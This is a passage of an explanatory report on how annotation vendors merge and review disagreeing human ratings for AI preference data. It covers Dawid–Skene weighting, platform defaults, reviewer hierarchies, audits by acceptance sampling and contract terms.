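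The rule also raises measured agreement by construction. With only two possible answers, at least three of any five raters must agree, so keeping the three closest would produce perfect agreement even if everyone clicked at random. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale but still present. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after several improvements. Some of that rise was a real gain from clearer guidance to raters. Removing items on which raters disagreed then raised it to its final value of 0.791.

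*Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, found much lower agreement when it examined individual judgements, with a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four raters for each pair of replies. It looked at which reply raters preferred, so its HelpSteer2 figure may not measure quite the same thing as the helpfulness figures.

Buyers have a reason to want higher agreement scores. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data*, a guide from the maker of a labelling tool, tells clients that a kappa below about 0.6 means raters interpreted the task differently, and that training on such labels teaches a model noise. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings were below that threshold at first and comfortably above it when finished, but its finished ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity were still below it. Yet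 the guide also says that preferences have no ground truth and that close comparisons are the most useful for training. A vendor can reach 0.6 by clarifying the guideline, but also by removing close comparisons or the raters who disagree about them. The client would need the discarded ratings to know which the vendor had done.

The resulting data can still train a good reward model. A model trained on HelpSteer2 topped the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024 with only about ten thousand pairs of replies. But this is weak evidence for dropping outliers in particular, because Wang, Dong and colleagues had also improved the replies, prompts and instructions. RewardBench checks whether a model gives a higher score to the reply already marked as better, so it doesn't measure whether the model can detect disagreement among people.

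### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A vendor can give some raters' votes more weight instead of removing raters. *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* describes Appen's simple version, which gives each rater a trust score, adds up the scores behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. In its example, eight people choose between beef, chicken and vegetables. Those who chose beef have a combined trust of 4.47 out of a total of 7.25, so beef wins with a "confidence" of 0.617.

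Adding up raters' trust scores rarely overturns a majority. Suppose every rater still on a job has a trust score between 0.7 and 1. If three raters choose A and two choose B, A's total is at least 2.1 and B's is at most 2.0, so A always wins.

Jobs without gold items can base trust scores on a measure that Appen calls Wawa, or worker agreement with aggregate. Appen's *Calculating Worker Agreement with Aggregate (Wawa)* defines it as the share of a rater's answers that match the merged answers, so a rater who matches on four items out of six scores 67%. On contested items in the filtered pool, with a majority of three, an A-rater would score about 89% and a B-rater about 51%, even though both apply their own view consistently. Someone who clicks at random would score about 68%, well above the B-rater.

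Some software uses these scores to weight the votes. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), which compares methods of merging labels, describes a form of Wawa that repeatedly adjusts each rater's weight according to their agreement with the current consensus. Each time a B-rater is outvoted, their next vote counts for less, which makes them more likely to be outvoted again.

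#### The Dawid–Skene model

The classic method for estimating reliability without an answer key comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate individual observers' error rates from patient records without knowing the patients' true responses.

Their model assumes that each item *i* has one true answer, *c*, which nobody observes. Let π(c) be the share of items whose true answer is *c*. Each rater *w* has a table of error rates, e_w(k | c), which gives the probability that the rater answers *k* when the truth is *c*. The table can capture a particular bias, such as a rater who often mistakes politeness for flattery but rarely does the reverse. If k_iw is rater *w*'s answer to item *i*, and raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, then:

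P(c is the true answer to i | the raters' answers) ∝ π(c) × ∏_w e_w(k_iw | c)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities for all possible answers must then be scaled to add up to one. The difficulty is that estimating the error rates requires the true answers, and estimating the true answers requires the error rates. The expectation–maximisation algorithm, or EM, alternates between the two. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculations, which come to this:

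1. Start with a guess at T_i(c), the probability that *c* is the true answer to item *i*. The share of raters who chose *c* is a common starting point.
2. Estimate how common each answer is: π(c) = Σ_i T_i(c) / N, where N is the number of items.
3. Estimate each rater's error rates: e_w(k | c) is the sum of T_i(c) over the items to which the rater answered *k*, divided by the sum of T_i(c) over all the items they judged.
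4. Recalculate T_i(c) from the formula above, using the new estimates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates barely change, then give each item the answer with the highest probability.

EM is also used in a commercial service, Amazon Web Services' Ground Truth. Its documentation page *Annotation consolidation* describes a variant of EM that estimates parameters for each worker and combines their answers in text and image classification. By default, three workers label each item. The service no longer takes new customers.

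#### When one rater outweighs seven

The formula becomes a weighted vote in the simplest case, with two equally common answers and raters who are equally accurate on both. A rater with accuracy *p* then has a weight of:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) traces the optimal rule when annotators' error rates are known, which uses log-odds weights, to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). It presents Dawid–Skene as an approximation for when no true answers are available.

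A rater scored as 95% accurate has a weight of ln(19), or 2.94. A rater scored as 60% accurate has a weight of ln(1.5), or 0.41, so seven such raters together have a weight of 2.84. If all seven disagree with the 95% rater, the rule therefore selects the 95% rater's answer. Under the model, the probability that this answer is right is only about 53%, but a client who receives just the selected answer cannot see how close the decision was.

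This makes sense when the scores measure skill. One specialist may well read an X-ray more accurately than seven people who are mostly guessing. But on a contested item, the scores partly measure how often a rater agrees with everyone else.

Suppose a job consists entirely of items like the short story, with the replies in random order, and the model has converged on view A's answer as the truth for each one. It then estimates that A-raters are 90% accurate and B-raters are 20% accurate. An accuracy below 50% gives a rater's votes negative weight, because the answer the rater rejected is more likely to be right. The model therefore counts a B-rater's vote for B as evidence for A. If three B-raters vote for B and two A-raters vote for A, a simple majority gives B, but the model assigns A a probability above 99.9%.

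Few real jobs would be that extreme, so suppose that only a fifth of the items are contested and that every rater gets 95% of the clear ones right. The estimated accuracies are now 94% for A-raters and 80% for B-raters, with weights of 2.75 and 1.39. Two A-raters still outvote three B-raters, by 5.50 to 4.16, even on clear items, where the B-raters are just as accurate. If only a tenth of the items are contested, three B-raters narrowly outvote two A-raters, so the harm depends heavily on the share of contested items.

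#### When the model is right

The Dawid–Skene model works well when each item has one true answer and raters make their errors independently. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) meets both conditions by design. Three, five or seven simulated raters voted on each item, and each matched the true label with a set accuracy. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points when no rater was deliberately unhelpful, and rose to 8.7–10.8 points when raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. These results are good reasons to use the model for sorting groceries into price categories.

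Contested items violate both conditions. They may have no single true answer, and B-raters depart from the majority on the same items and in the same direction. That pattern can help a vendor notice B-raters, but the vendor would have to compare raters with one another, because B-raters and people clicking at random both look poor when compared only with the consensus. In the worked example, two B-raters would agree with each other on 68% of contested items, while two people clicking at random would agree on 50%.

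Anchoring the estimates to trusted labels can help with factual tasks. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) merged the answers of two language models this way, starting from 400 human gold labels. On a value question, the trusted labels have the same weakness as a contested gold item.

Newer models make different assumptions about disagreement. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* describes MACE as assuming that raters either give the true label or produce noise, so MACE cannot represent a considered minority view. GLAD estimates each rater's ability α and a value β for each item, which is higher for easier items. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). An item that splits the pool can get a β close to zero, so that GLAD attributes the split to the item as well as the raters. This penalises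 B-raters less, but it still treats a contested item as a difficult one that a more able rater would get right.

### Silent defaults

Sometimes the consensus rule is just a platform's default setting. On Labelbox, the first set of annotations entered for an item counts as the "consensus" unless a reviewer chooses another, even if the next rater disagrees. A project can also turn these consensus winners into benchmarks, Labelbox's term for gold items. One rater's answer could therefore become the standard for scoring others without anyone having compared it with the alternatives.

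Other platforms have different defaults. RedBrick AI selects the set of annotations with the highest agreement score as the "Best Version", which favours the rater closest to everyone else. Centaur Labs' documentation page *Classification* describes a majority label that is chosen at random when the top answers tie. Its example consensus threshold is three raters and 75% agreement. Two out of three is only 67%, so an item with exactly three judgements meets the threshold only if all three agree.

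These defaults affect the minority in the worked example quite differently. If raters reach items in random order, keeping the first answer amounts to using one rater, so B would win 23% of the contested items, compared with 13% under a majority of three. Over a large job, keeping the first answer would therefore preserve the division in the pool better than a vote. But the label on any one item would depend on chance, and the order may not be random. If the fastest workers tend to answer first, the default favours any views they share.

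### The Centific audit

Staff at the vendor Centific documented one such default in October 2026, in *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji 2026). They examined the records behind a benchmark for finding personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. The benchmark contained 24,939 prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic.

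Raters marked pieces of personal data and labelled each by type. They disagreed mostly about boundaries, such as whether a title belongs to a name or a country code belongs to a phone number. When two raters marked exactly the same text, they gave it the same type about 97% of the time. The audit is therefore evidence about how a vendor's process handles disagreement, but because few of the disputes were about values, it does not show how often Centific or anyone else settles value questions this way.

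Two raters independently marked nearly every prompt. A third pass was meant to adjudicate disagreements, but it missed some and covered some prompts on which the raters had agreed. The records do not show how the vendor selected prompts for it. When the two raters differed and there was no third pass, the process kept the first rater's version in 98.7% of cases. No published description of the benchmark mentioned this default, which settled 10.6% of all prompts, from 4.2% in Chinese to 16.5% in Arabic.

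When the third pass handled a disagreement, the delivered label matched the second rater's version 42.3% of the time and the first rater's 38.5%. The advantage of going first came from the disagreements that nobody had adjudicated.

Experts had also relabelled about a tenth of the prompts from scratch, which gave Kulshreshtha and colleagues 2,628 prompts to compare. The experts' labels differed from the shipped ones on 22.0% of these prompts, from 17.3% in Portuguese to 29.9% in Arabic. The default cannot explain all of these differences, because it settled only about half as many prompts. The experts must also have departed from labels that the two raters had agreed on or a third pass had covered. Kulshreshtha and colleagues treat both versions as defensible and do not assume the experts were always right.

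They then measured how much the choice of reference affects a benchmark score. They treated each rater's markings as a system's output and scored them against the shipped labels, then against the experts' version. The metric was F1, a score out of 100 that falls for missed items and false ones.

| Output being scored | Against shipped labels | Against expert labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
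| First rater | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
| Second rater | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |

With all six languages pooled, the first rater's lead of 2.83 points became a near tie. In Hindi, the first rater's score fell by 7.55 points, while in Swedish the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the difference is circular, because the first rater's work was compared with labels that often copied it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried removing every prompt whose shipped label matched either rater, but only 135 remained, too few to show whether any advantage would persist. They also had no model outputs to test, so the size of the effect on an actual leaderboard is unknown. A system that drew boundaries as the first raters did would still have had an advantage unrelated to finding more personal data.

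The records do not identify individual raters, so "first rater" means a position that many people may have filled. The audit therefore cannot show that one person's habits shaped the benchmark. If a vendor always gave the first pass to its senior raters, the same default would let their habits influence the outcome of every unadjudicated dispute. On a job like Lily, those habits might include a view on whether a rejected writer deserves a kind word.

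Before release, Centific also merged 25 types of personal data into 17, putting national identity numbers, tax identifiers and permanent account numbers into a single class. Raters had repeatedly confused two of those types. After the merge, their differing answers counted as agreement, although nobody had resolved the confusion.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend checking for a biased default by counting how often the final labels exactly match each rater's version. The final labels matched the first rater on 83.4% of the audited prompts and the second on 76.1%, while the experts' version matched each rater on about 70.5%. A vendor that keeps the original judgements can run this check with almost no extra work. It would also have to compare how often each rater is outvoted across similar items to detect a majority rule that favours one side of a value dispute.

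## Reviewer tiers: who may change a label

After the majority vote in the worked example, 13% of the contested items still have B as their label. The vendor's reviewers then check some or all of the finished items. Unlike the voting rule, which only counts answers, a reviewer can read the short story, judge the two replies and change the label from B to A.

### From rater to client contact

Several people can check a label before delivery. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 data workers in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. At their companies, a quality-control analyst, or reviewer, checks everything a rater has marked in every file. A senior analyst or the team lead then checks a random sample of the reviewed work, and the project manager makes the last check. There is about one reviewer for every four or five raters. One worker said the daily targets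 were 65 images for a rater and 250 for a reviewer. Over a nine-hour day, that is about eight minutes per image for the rater and two for the reviewer.

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) found similar ranks at labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Job titles vary, so the table combines the arrangements in the two studies.

| Rung | What they may do |
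|---|---|
| Rater | Gives the first answer and can put questions to the rung above |
| Reviewer | Confirms, corrects or returns the answer |
| Team lead | Hands out work, answers questions that reviewers cannot, and sometimes samples reviewed work |
| Quality analyst | Measures accuracy and answers questions that team leads cannot |
| Project manager | Briefs the team, sometimes chooses the raters, and may make the last check before delivery |
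| Client contact | Has the final say on questions that get this far, and can reject finished work |

Small companies merge these jobs. At one in Sofia, a worker code-named Ali chose the raters for one project, briefed them, answered their questions and reviewed their work every day. The founder did the final quality control on every project.

Reviewers are often former raters. In the Indian companies, raters typically became reviewers after about six months, and in one case after three. Of the 25 workers, 22 had moved up at least once, but only two had risen above senior reviewer. Nati, a quality analyst in Buenos Aires, also started as a rater and then became a reviewer, according to *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of data work in Argentina and Venezuela.

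The reviewer who overrules a rater on the short story may therefore have only a few months' more experience, and may have passed the same entry test. In the worked example, a reviewer picked at random from the pool has an 82% chance of holding view A. If the vendor instead promotes the raters who agree most often with the merged labels, nearly all its reviewers will hold view A, because raters who hold view B are often outvoted.

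### Editing, returning and rejecting

A reviewer's most direct power is to replace a label. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), which drew on a workshop with more than 30 project managers at Bloomberg, recommends software that lets managers remove or replace wrong labels before the data goes any further.

IBM's reviewers could accept a rater's work, reject it, or edit it before accepting it. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, in which raters created conversations where a chatbot answers questions from a set of documents. The vendor's quality staff first rejected 309 of the 800 conversations its raters created. IBM's reviewers then examined some of the vendor's remaining conversations and accepted 69% of them. If those were typical,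 about 42 of every 100 conversations passed both checks. The vendor's raters earned money only for accepted conversations.

The reviewers also accepted 87% of the conversations by IBM's in-house raters. The reviewers were in-house raters themselves, so they may have been more lenient toward work that resembled their own. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because IBM had asked for variety and the in-house conversations drew on more than twice as many different passages.

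A reviewer can also refuse an answer without supplying another. For *ImageReward* (2023), which collected preferences between AI-generated images, hired inspectors checked every rating and sent invalid ones to a different rater. With repeated use, this has nearly the same effect as editing the labels. Suppose an inspector with view A checks every label in the worked example, refuses nine in ten of the B labels and accepts all the A labels. If the inspector writes A on the refused items, 1.3% of the contested labels end up as B. If another rater from the pool relabels each refused item, and the inspector checks the new answer in the same way, 1.7% do.

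Removing a rater prevents every label that person would have given later. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a rater could be removed for two poor written explanations. Somebody has to decide which explanations are poor, but a rater with an unusual preference at least gets a chance to defend it.

Some projects require more than one reviewer to agree before rejecting work. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked raters to judge different qualities of a reply separately. The vendor's quality-control team reviewed each batch before the researchers did, and at least two researchers had to agree to reject a batch.

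### The gas-station project

Miceli and colleagues observed such a hierarchy during several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They also conducted 24 interviews, mostly with raters and managers at these companies. The rest were with managers at larger labelling companies and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images. The Buenos Aires company employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them the legal minimum wage. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East.

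Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, explained that raters bring difficult questions to her, and if she can't answer one, she asks the team leader. The leader can pass it to the quality analysts, who can ask the contact person at the client. The client has the final say. Miceli and colleagues found that people at both companies usually settled doubts by asking someone above them, and less often by talking with colleagues or comparing raters' answers.

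The client normally supplies the categories as well, but in one Buenos Aires project it left them to the vendor. As a trial, a large local corporation had asked several labelling companies to count and classify vehicles in the same gas station video, and it planned to hire the best one. Three raters, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first hour together. They tried to count everything at once, lost track, and agreed on five categories: cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. During the count, raters suggested adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the quality analyst approved them. The team also had to decide whether an SUV is a car, and whether ambulances and police cars need their own categories.

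The team was setting norms, because the instructions left the categories open and its choices then governed how everyone labelled the vehicles. The raters took part by proposing new categories, but both the leader and the analyst had to approve a category before it was added.

The team did not enjoy its freedom, and several members worried about not knowing what the client expected. Elisabeth said they weren't used to such ambiguity. She recalled being sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it, and then concluding that she had been wrong. Nati, the quality analyst, said of their method, "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

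Giving each rater a single category to count saved a lot of time but left too few reviewers to check the counts, and Nati said the client would not pay for cross-checking. But she saw an opportunity in the project's openness, because the client might buy more hours if her department could produce useful quality statistics.

### Guessing on the client's behalf

The client can overrule everyone at the vendor, but only on questions it hears about. In the Indian companies, a problem reached the client only if raters, reviewers and team leads couldn't resolve it. *The Data-Production Dispositif* found that raters' concerns at a Buenos Aires company hardly ever reached clients. This only weakly confirms the earlier study, because both seem to cover the same company, with the same Nati in the quality department.

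IBM's researchers wanted to talk to the vendor's raters but could not. They met weekly with the vendor's representative, who relayed the raters' questions. The researchers sent back answers in batches, and the representative chose how to pass them on. So even when the client answers a question, someone at the vendor may decide how much of the answer the raters hear.

A quality analyst who guesses what the client wants is not necessarily imposing a personal taste. Nati, for instance, wanted to win a contract. An analyst on a project like Lily who thinks the rejected writer deserves a kind word may still choose reply B if they believe OpenAI would prefer it. But such an analyst has little to go on. A company that counts vehicles at a gas station probably has a commercial use for the numbers, which helps with the question about SUVs. The phrase "appropriately warm" gives no similar clue to what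 the client wants, so two conscientious analysts could easily guess differently, and the labels would depend on which of them got the question.

The Buenos Aires company's influence started earlier with its largest client, an e-commerce business. The company's project managers and team leaders wrote the instructions with the client, then answered raters' questions about them. These staff can probably guess what the client wants better than most, but they also help decide what it has asked for.

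Escalation works only if someone has a question. In Sofia, a client wanted faces labelled by sex, age and ethnicity, with categories including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". Of the three projects that Miceli and colleagues describe in detail, this one comes closest to a value question. The researchers found the labels far from straightforward, but the raters thought the work was easy, and Ali said nobody had asked him about the labels. The company's founder, who considered the project one of its most controversial, said that when in doubt they would usually do whatever the client said.

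Miceli and colleagues limit their findings to image labelling at companies that hire vulnerable workers. Most of the raters they met found their labels self-evident. Raters who judge a chatbot's tone will probably have more doubts, so they may ask more questions. They may also trust their own opinion more readily, since a client has no obvious expertise in comforting a disappointed writer.

### Consensus meetings

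Some vendors have raters settle disagreements among themselves. One is GlobalLogic, which supplies workers to rate the replies of Google's chatbot, Gemini. Bansal (2025) spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers for the Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*. One said that other raters judge the same cases after her, and that raters who disagree hold a consensus meeting. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

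This is one worker's testimony, and she did not say how often it happened. GlobalLogic declined to comment, while Google said that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group. Some of the worker's tasks involved questions such as "when is corruption good?", on which a confident speaker could have a lot of influence.

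If how forcefully raters argue is unrelated to which view they hold, such meetings give view B more labels than majority voting does. Two raters from the pool in the worked example would disagree on about 35% of contested items. If each side won half the arguments, B would get 23% of the labels, the same as with a single rater. If A-raters won three arguments in four, perhaps because reviewers usually back them, B would get 14%. In both cases the final ratings agree perfectly, so a client that uses agreement as a quality score would not see that the raters had disagreed.

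Tseng and colleagues advise raters not to confer on tasks that call for subjective judgement, because conferring introduces bias. They also discourage raters from asking managers questions during these tasks, since the answers would skew the results. Instead, managers can hold a debrief after raters have finished a certain number of items, and write down any guidance they give. If that guidance goes beyond the guideline, managers should consider changing the guideline.

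This advice suits a descriptive task better than a prescriptive one. A rater who must apply the client's rule about flattery but cannot ask what it means will use their own idea of flattery instead, as the control group in the hate-speech experiment seems to have done.

### How far direct edits reach

Suppose that a reviewer with view A sees a random third of the items in the worked example, changes nine in ten of the B labels to A and leaves the A labels alone. If *b* is B's share before review, *s* the share of items the reviewer sees and *r* the share of B labels they reverse, then:

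B's share after review = b × (1 − s × r) = 0.134 × (1 − 1/3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.094

The reviewer has a strong and consistent bias, yet B falls only from 13% to about 9%. Reversing every B label they saw would barely change this, because they never see two-thirds of them.

Random sampling is a strong safeguard here but an inefficient way to find mistakes. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend that managers prioritize items on which raters disagreed, and raters whose answers differ most from everyone else's. Of the 134 B labels per 1,000 contested items, 122 come from two-to-one votes, so this method quickly leads the reviewer to most of them.

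It doesn't take more staff time either. If, as before, a fifth of the job's items are contested and raters get the clear ones right 95% of the time, the three raters would split on about 22% of all items. A reviewer with time to check a third of the items could therefore review every split.

| Items the reviewer sees | B's share of contested labels afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4% |
| A random tenth | 12.2% |
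| A random third | 9.4% |
| Every item on which raters split | 2.4% |
| Every item | 1.3% |

The last row is realistic for the Indian companies, where the first reviewer checks everything. But a reviewer with two minutes per image has good reason to approve anything that is not plainly wrong, so the real reversal rate on arguable items might be far below nine in ten. Careful review at IBM took 30 to 45 minutes per conversation, about as long as the vendor's raters spent creating one.

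Tseng and colleagues suggest checking a larger sample of the work when the error rate is higher than expected, and a smaller one when it is lower. If a reviewer records B labels as errors, the error rate rises, which is a reason to check more.

### Do raters anticipate the reviewer?

A reviewer who sees only a random sample can have a larger effect if raters start giving the answers they think the reviewer wants. If B-raters answered like A-raters on half of the contested items, B's share after the majority vote would fall from 13% to 7% before the reviewer changed any labels. If they did so on all of them, it would fall to under 3%.

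Raters could quickly learn what the reviewer wants. Suppose the reviewer checks a random third of individual ratings before the vote and returns nine in ten of the B answers among them. Each B answer then has a 30% chance of coming back, and a rater who gives ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one back.

Returned work can also add to raters' workload. In the Indian companies, raters got their errors back the next morning and had to correct them on top of that day's target. A defensible objection didn't necessarily help. One worker complained that a client had rejected images because the raters had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guideline. He argued that the distinction made no difference behind a roadside fence, where the car would never go, but the company attributed his objection to laziness.

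*The Data-Production Dispositif*, which draws on 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents, has the best evidence that raters are under pressure to anticipate what the client might want. Managers in Buenos Aires constantly encouraged them to do so. Instructions on labelling platforms were blunter. One set told raters that the client valued their individual opinion, but warned that anyone who gave low-quality responses would lose both their pay and their access to the work. That threat was hard to ignore for some of the Venezuelan workers, who had no other income.

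The study also describes Gonzalo, who labelled hateful social media posts on a platform in Venezuela. The instructions gave plenty of examples, but the real posts were rarely so simple, and the client marked answers wrong when it disagreed with them. Gonzalo thought the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino reader would take it differently. A rater in that position can answer honestly and lose marks, or give the answer they think the client wants and keep the work. Gonzalo did not say how often raters choose the client's answer.

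Elisabeth's experience in Buenos Aires suggests that some raters accept corrections as right rather than just comply with them. After the client corrected her, she came to believe that her own interpretation was wrong. A B-rater who gave up their view of the short story in this way would produce the same labels as one who kept it quiet, but would probably continue to do so after the reviewer had left.

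These interviews and instructions show that raters have a motive to anticipate their reviewers' views, but not how many labels this changes. To measure that, a vendor could randomly assign raters to reviewers known to hold opposite views on praise, then compare the raters' first answers a few weeks later.

Raters also can't anticipate a reviewer's verdict unless they know what the reviewer wants, and often they don't. At IBM, ten of the vendor's raters who answered a survey had each created more than 100 conversations and were paid only for accepted work, yet three of the ten described the steps of the task in the wrong order. The GlobalLogic worker who described the consensus meetings said guidelines changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently, which must also make a reviewer's verdict hard to predict.

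According to an internal document that Cox obtained in September 2026, reviewers on OpenAI's projects may not tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, because a rater who knows the signs can hide them. The signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, but reviewers must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not rely on a single clue. They may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable, or write their own comments with Grammarly. Contractors also post suspicious examples on Slack and ask one another whether AI wrote them. One told Cox that the answer was usually yes.

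Vendors have a legitimate reason to look for raters who use AI, since a client that pays for a person's opinion of the short story should not get a chatbot's, especially when the ratings are meant to make the chatbot flatter less. Secrecy makes sense against cheats, but an honest rater who works fast and writes in stock phrases cannot answer a suspicion that nobody explains. That rater may lose the job, since the vendor Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. If reviewers also didn't explain why they returned a rating for being too warm, raters would have to infer the rule from the ratings they got back. Some would probably conclude that all praise was forbidden, including praise the reviewer would have accepted.

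## Audits and client overrides: who accepts the finished data

A reviewer changes individual labels, so one who sees only a random sample leaves most of the data unchanged. An auditor may also see only a sample, but the auditor's verdict applies to the whole batch. If the short story and a few similar items are in that sample, they can affect whether the vendor gets paid for thousands of other labels.

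The vendor and the client may both audit the data. The vendor's internal auditor checks finished work before delivery, largely to find out whether the client will accept it. The client's auditor checks it after delivery and can accept the batch, send it back or refuse to pay. The internal auditor will tend to apply the client's standard, because the vendor gains little by passing a batch that the client then rejects.

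### Judging a batch by its sample

The usual statistical method, acceptance sampling, comes from manufacturing, and the US military used it to check equipment on delivery. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) proposed using it for labelled data. An auditor draws *n* items at random and marks each label correct or incorrect. If more than *c* are incorrect, the auditor rejects the whole batch.

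A sample can mislead in two ways. The producer's risk, α, is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk, β, is the chance of accepting a bad one. The client picks an error rate it would be happy with, p_a, and one it would not tolerate, p_r. If X is the number of errors in the sample, *n* and *c* must satisfy:

P(X ≤ c; p_a, n) ≥ 1 − α

P(X ≤ c; p_r, n) ≤ β

Suppose the auditor checks 100 items from a large batch and accepts the batch if at most five are wrong. The number of errors found then follows a binomial distribution. If 2% of the labels in the batch are plain mistakes, it passes 98% of the time, and if 10% are, it passes only 6% of the time. Between those rates the result depends heavily on luck, and a batch with a 5% error rate passes 62% of the time.

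A more precise audit requires checking many more items. According to Klie and colleagues, a sample of 100 from a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 5% gives an estimate of roughly 5%, plus or minus four points. To tell a 1% error rate from a 3% one, with α at 1% and β at 10%, the auditor would have to inspect 428 of the 1,000 items and allow eight errors. Checking items one by one and stopping as soon as the result is clear can save up to half the work compared with estimating the error rate. Klie and colleagues also report that labelling projects mostly choose their sample sizes without statistical justification.

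### When the auditor holds a different view

The method treats every label as either correct or incorrect, no matter who checks it. Suppose a tenth of the items in the batch are contested and the auditor disagrees with the delivered label on half of them. These disagreements add five points to the two points from plain mistakes, so the measured error rate is about 7%. The batch now passes 29% of the time, although the raters were as careful as before.

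An error rate alone doesn't show whether the labels are faulty or one auditor happens to dislike them. CoNLL 2003, a well-known dataset for finding names in text, has errors in 6.4% of its sentences, and Klie and colleagues found that simulated audits rejected it almost every time, as they should have. But a batch of careful labels could also get a measured error rate of 7% if the auditor disagreed with enough of them.

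A vendor whose batch fails can try to remove the remaining mistakes or try to match the auditor.

| Batch | Measured error rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% mistakes, no contested items | 2% | 98% |
| 2% mistakes, auditor disagrees on half of the contested items | 7% | 29% |
| No mistakes, auditor disagrees on half of the contested items | 5% | 62% |
| 2% mistakes, auditor disagrees on a tenth of the contested items | 3% | 92% |

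Even if its raters were perfectly careful, the vendor would still face a 38% chance of rejection. Learning the auditor's view works much better and is probably cheaper, since a few rejection notes in which the auditor objects to gushing replies may be enough. Every rater on the job then works to match the auditor's private judgement. The vendor could instead ask the client to write the rule into the guideline or leave contested items out of the count, but somebody would first have to notice that most of the "errors" were disagreements.

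The audit result also depends on who does the audit. In the worked example from the earlier sections, the entry test and a majority vote leave 87% of contested items labelled A. An auditor who chooses as A-raters do would disagree with about 21% of the labels on contested items, and one who chooses as B-raters do would disagree with about 72%. If a tenth of the batch is contested and 2% of the batch's labels are mistakes, the batch passes 78% of the time with the first auditor and 9% with the second.

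There is no public figure for the share of audit errors that come from contested items. It may be close to zero on a job that checks whether code works, but it could easily be more than a tenth on a job about warmth and flattery.

### What a contract lets the client reject

An auditor's taste matters most if the contract lets the client reject work for any reason. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2021) advises people drafting service agreements to consider whether the client may reject work at its sole discretion or only if the work fails to meet the specifications.

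Google's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) sets out its standard terms for contractors, which cover services in general and not labelling in particular. It normally gives Google ten business days to inspect what it receives. Google may reject work that does not meet the specifications or the contractor's warranties, but it must explain why in writing. The contractor must then correct the work for free if Google asks, and otherwise Google need not pay for it. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a vendor's template, gives the customer five business days to request revisions and explain the reasons in reasonable detail.

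Under these terms, an auditor who finds reply A gushing can cite "appropriately warm" as a specification, even if the guideline doesn't mention praise. A vendor that delivers the short story with A as its label is therefore less protected than it seems. The vendor could argue that A is appropriately warm, but few vendors will want that argument with a client whose next order they hope to win.

Under both agreements, work counts as accepted if the client does not reject it in time. Appen also counts "productive use" as acceptance, which would presumably include training a model on the labels. Sama's *Master Service Agreement*, which is worded for image annotation, treats work as accepted on delivery unless the project's statement of work sets out a procedure. On Toloka, a client who chooses to review answers by hand sets a review period of 1 to 21 days, after which the platform automatically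 accepts any answers the client has not rejected. A client can therefore let the vendor's labels stand without making any decision about them, in which case the vendor's quality-control staff will have made the final decision on the short story.

Neither Appen nor Sama guarantees accuracy. Both promise work that meets general industry standards, and if it doesn't, they will redo it or, failing that, refund the fee. Sampling rates and accuracy targets presumably go into each project's statement of work, which companies have little reason to publish. Second Talent's guide suggests a target of at least 97% accuracy on a random 10% sample, with free relabelling of the batch if the vendor misses it. These are example terms, so they don't show what any AI developer has signed. In a sample of 100, they would allow three errors. A batch with 2% errors would pass 86% of the time, and one with 7% errors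 would pass 7% of the time.

Raters can bear some of the cost of a rejection. Toloka does not pay them for rejected tasks, though they can challenge the result. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work* recommends that clients reject work only from people who are clearly making no effort, and calls it inappropriate to penalise someone for misinterpreting what the client wanted. That advice would protect a careful B-rater, but the client decides whether to follow it.

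### Overriding individual labels

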